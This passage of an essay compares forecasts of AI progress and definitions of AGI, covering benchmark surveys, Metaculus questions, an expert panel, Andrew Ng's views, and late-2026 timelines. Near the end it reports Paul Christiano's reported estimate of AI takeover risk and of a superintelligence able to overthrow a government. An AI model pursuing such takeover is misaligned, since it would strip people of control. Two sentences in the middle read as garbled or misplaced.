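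In spring 2026 the panel also forecast a measure from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which estimates the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI can complete with a success rate of at least 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute still counts this as within the forecast range.

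### A survey of people who expected fast progress

AI Digest's survey is the most useful record of how well people who believe the hype forecast AI progress, which underestimates by cautious experts don't show. Its 421 respondents mostly found it through the organisation's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They made their predictions for the end of 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

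| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
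| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

If these forecasters had believed exaggerated claims about AI, most of their predictions should have been too high. Only two were, and one of those was about public opinion.

Their revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the survey gave them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. The correct baseline for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made the same mistake. In Planned Obsolescence, she describes her forecasts as somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of what people usually assume about AI enthusiasts.

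Revenue is also the hardest item in the table to dismiss as test preparation, because customers were paying. Revenue doesn't prove that they got their money's worth, and most of McKinsey's respondents still attributed no operating profit to AI.

The survey is weaker evidence about AGI itself. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the following year's progress about as well as those who expected them later, so we can learn little from short-term accuracy about who has the right date for AGI. These volunteers also followed AI closely, unlike the high-school students Ng is worried about.

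### Dates that depend on the question

Metaculus has separate questions for a looser and a stricter kind of general AI. The looser question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the Loebner Prize type
- answer 90% of a set of questions that turn on what a pronoun refers to
- do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
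- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The stricter question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, build a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on a broad exam and a set of programming problems.

Around the middle of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the stricter definition. In an earlier snapshot, the forecast for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, so it had moved more than nine months earlier.

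The weak question shows how a precise definition can become outdated and hard to satisfy, even when it is looser than most. Its SAT condition made sense when researchers trained a model for one exam at a time. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly been trained on more than ten SAT papers, so it could solve a Millennium Prize problem and still fail this condition.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters.

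The panel's figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80% chance that it happens this century, so AGI by 2050 is slightly less likely than not. Journalists could easily shorten the forecast to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century.

Like the Imagining the Digital Future Center's question about scientific consensus, this one is about what experts will agree on, not what AI will be able to do. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal argues that respondents probably misread a question of this kind and recommends also asking directly how likely the progress is. The institute clarified the wording in its report but maintained that its main findings stood.

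The panel's forecast of 2050 is almost 20 years later than Metaculus's date for its stricter question. Different people made the forecasts, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Metaculus's question includes building a model car, which requires a robot. The panel's definition doesn't require a robot, but it does require mastering every office profession in the economy, which is a far larger job than the single task of building a model car.

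*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that individual forecasters generally moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, then later in 2025. Everyone in the collection who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A student who chose a degree based on expert opinion in 2025 would therefore have heard a quite different opinion a year later.

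### Ng's own forecasts

In January 2024 Ng put human-level AGI "at least decades away" in *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*. "Decades" must mean at least two, so nobody can confirm this forecast before 2044, though AGI could prove it wrong sooner. The panel's median expert put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and 50% by 2050, assuming it happens this century. Interpolating between those dates and allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century gives roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2044, and so roughly a 70% chance that Ng is right.

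I would be an odd use of the panel to stop there, however, given how badly it has underestimated AI's progress on tests.

 His definition also covers every intellectual task, including those nobody pays for, though unlike the panel's it sets no limit on cost.

Ng's complaint about executives is harder to score because it is less specific. In January 2026 he wrote that some were assuming AI would be more capable in one or two years "than any likely reality", but he did not say how capable. An executive who believed Amodei about software developers that month was expecting too much. One who had predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem and complete two in five freelance projects by the end of the year would have sounded just as rash, but would have been right. Ng wants companies to say exactly what they mean by AGI, and his own forecasts would be easier to score if they were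 as exact.

In The Batch's *Safer and sexier chatbots, better images through reasoning* (2025), he told an 18-year-old that there would be plenty of work for him "for decades hence". This forecast could hold even if his own AGI date is wrong, because people may still have useful work after AI can do most of it.

His more recent remarks have been about whether AI is dangerous. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that warnings of human extinction from AI were "much more science fiction than science", and that he accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In 2023 he had put that risk at about one in 10 million over a century. RT, the Russian state outlet, reported the accusation about regulation again in October in *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis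 digital'* (2026). Neither report gives a new date for AGI from him.

### Whether a high bar makes people complacent

Some people who worry about AI's dangers think definitions like Ng's also do harm. To perform "any intellectual task that a human can do", a machine would have to match both the person who can prove new theorems and the person who can write a great novel, which would make it more capable than any individual who has ever lived. But the phrase sounds like it describes an ordinary person's ability, so someone who hears that AGI is decades away may suppose that AI will remain less able than an ordinary person for decades. They think "AGI" should mean a level most people would pass, and "superintelligence" can cover anything beyond it.

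The usual reply is that people have spent years reading that AGI could transform or end the world. Calling a machine with average abilities AGI would mislead them too, because it might do neither. An average person is also a strange standard for work, since most people cannot do most jobs without training. Ng's Turing-AGI Test is more reasonable than his definition because it avoids much of this problem. It compares the AI with one skilled professional in one job and allows time to learn it.

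A related charge is that critics raise the bar whenever AI gets close to it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites chess, which people treated as a sign of real thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and notes that GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news. Shane Legg made the same charge in 2023, when he defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He said some people now wanted a bar most humans would fail, which he took as a sign of progress.

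Marcus replied that Legg was the one who had moved the bar, and compared this to lowering a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had offered Musk a bet on AGI with five criteria, two of which ordinary people could not meet without training. Marcus says the field generally found the criteria reasonable. He also argued that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at arithmetic.

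Marcus has a good point about the bet, because he wrote down his criteria before the argument began. The calculator example is less convincing. It shows that people want reliable tools, but a person who makes mistakes in long multiplication still has general intelligence.

Some of Marcus's examples of what AI could not do have held up better than others. He wrote in 2023 that language models could not stick to the explicit rules of a game, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Critics who use such examples should therefore say whether they are describing a current weakness or a lasting one. An outdated example doesn't mean that Marcus changed his bar for AGI, but a reader who remembered only the example would have been badly prepared for what AI could do in 2026.

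### What people expected in late 2026

In November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. He argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because companies mainly want methods that work and can test them, whereas mathematicians also want new ideas and deeper understanding.

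In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI can greatly speed up its own development with a fixed supply of chips. Better AI would find more efficient methods, which would produce still better AI, and this cycle might continue for a long time or soon run out of easy gains. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that the cycle will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%.

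Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that he sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover even within the next six to 12 months. He also gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year, whether or not it would do so.

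| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
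| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Ng | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | At least decades after January 2024 |

None of the forecasts in the first five rows depends on a low bar. Patel, Kokotajlo and Christiano are forecasting machines much more capable than an ordinary person, and they expect them sooner than Ng expects AGI. Erdil is the sceptic in his debate, but his median date for full automation is earlier than the panel's date for AGI. If these forecasters are wrong, they are wrong about the speed of progress, so a student who worries about AI after listening to any of them has not been misled by a loose definition.

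### Today's systems and the trend

Someone can reject both the claim that AGI has arrived and the claim that it is decades away, because the first is about today's systems and the second is about the trend. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

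A premature declaration of AGI can therefore mislead people in two opposite ways. Some believe it and overrate the AI they can buy now. Others try the product, find that it can't do their job, and dismiss warnings about future AI too. Nobody has measured how common the second reaction is, but it would leave people unprepared even though they were right to doubt the declaration.

If a company had announced in October 2025 that AI could already do half of all freelance projects, the claim would have been false, since the best system scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. But a manager who planned on 50% for November 2026 would have been about nine percentage points too high, while one who expected the rate to stay at 2.5% would have been 39 points too low. The false claim would have been the better guide for plans taking effect a year later. A manager who believed it and dismissed the freelancers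 that week, however, would have spent most of the year with work no client would accept.
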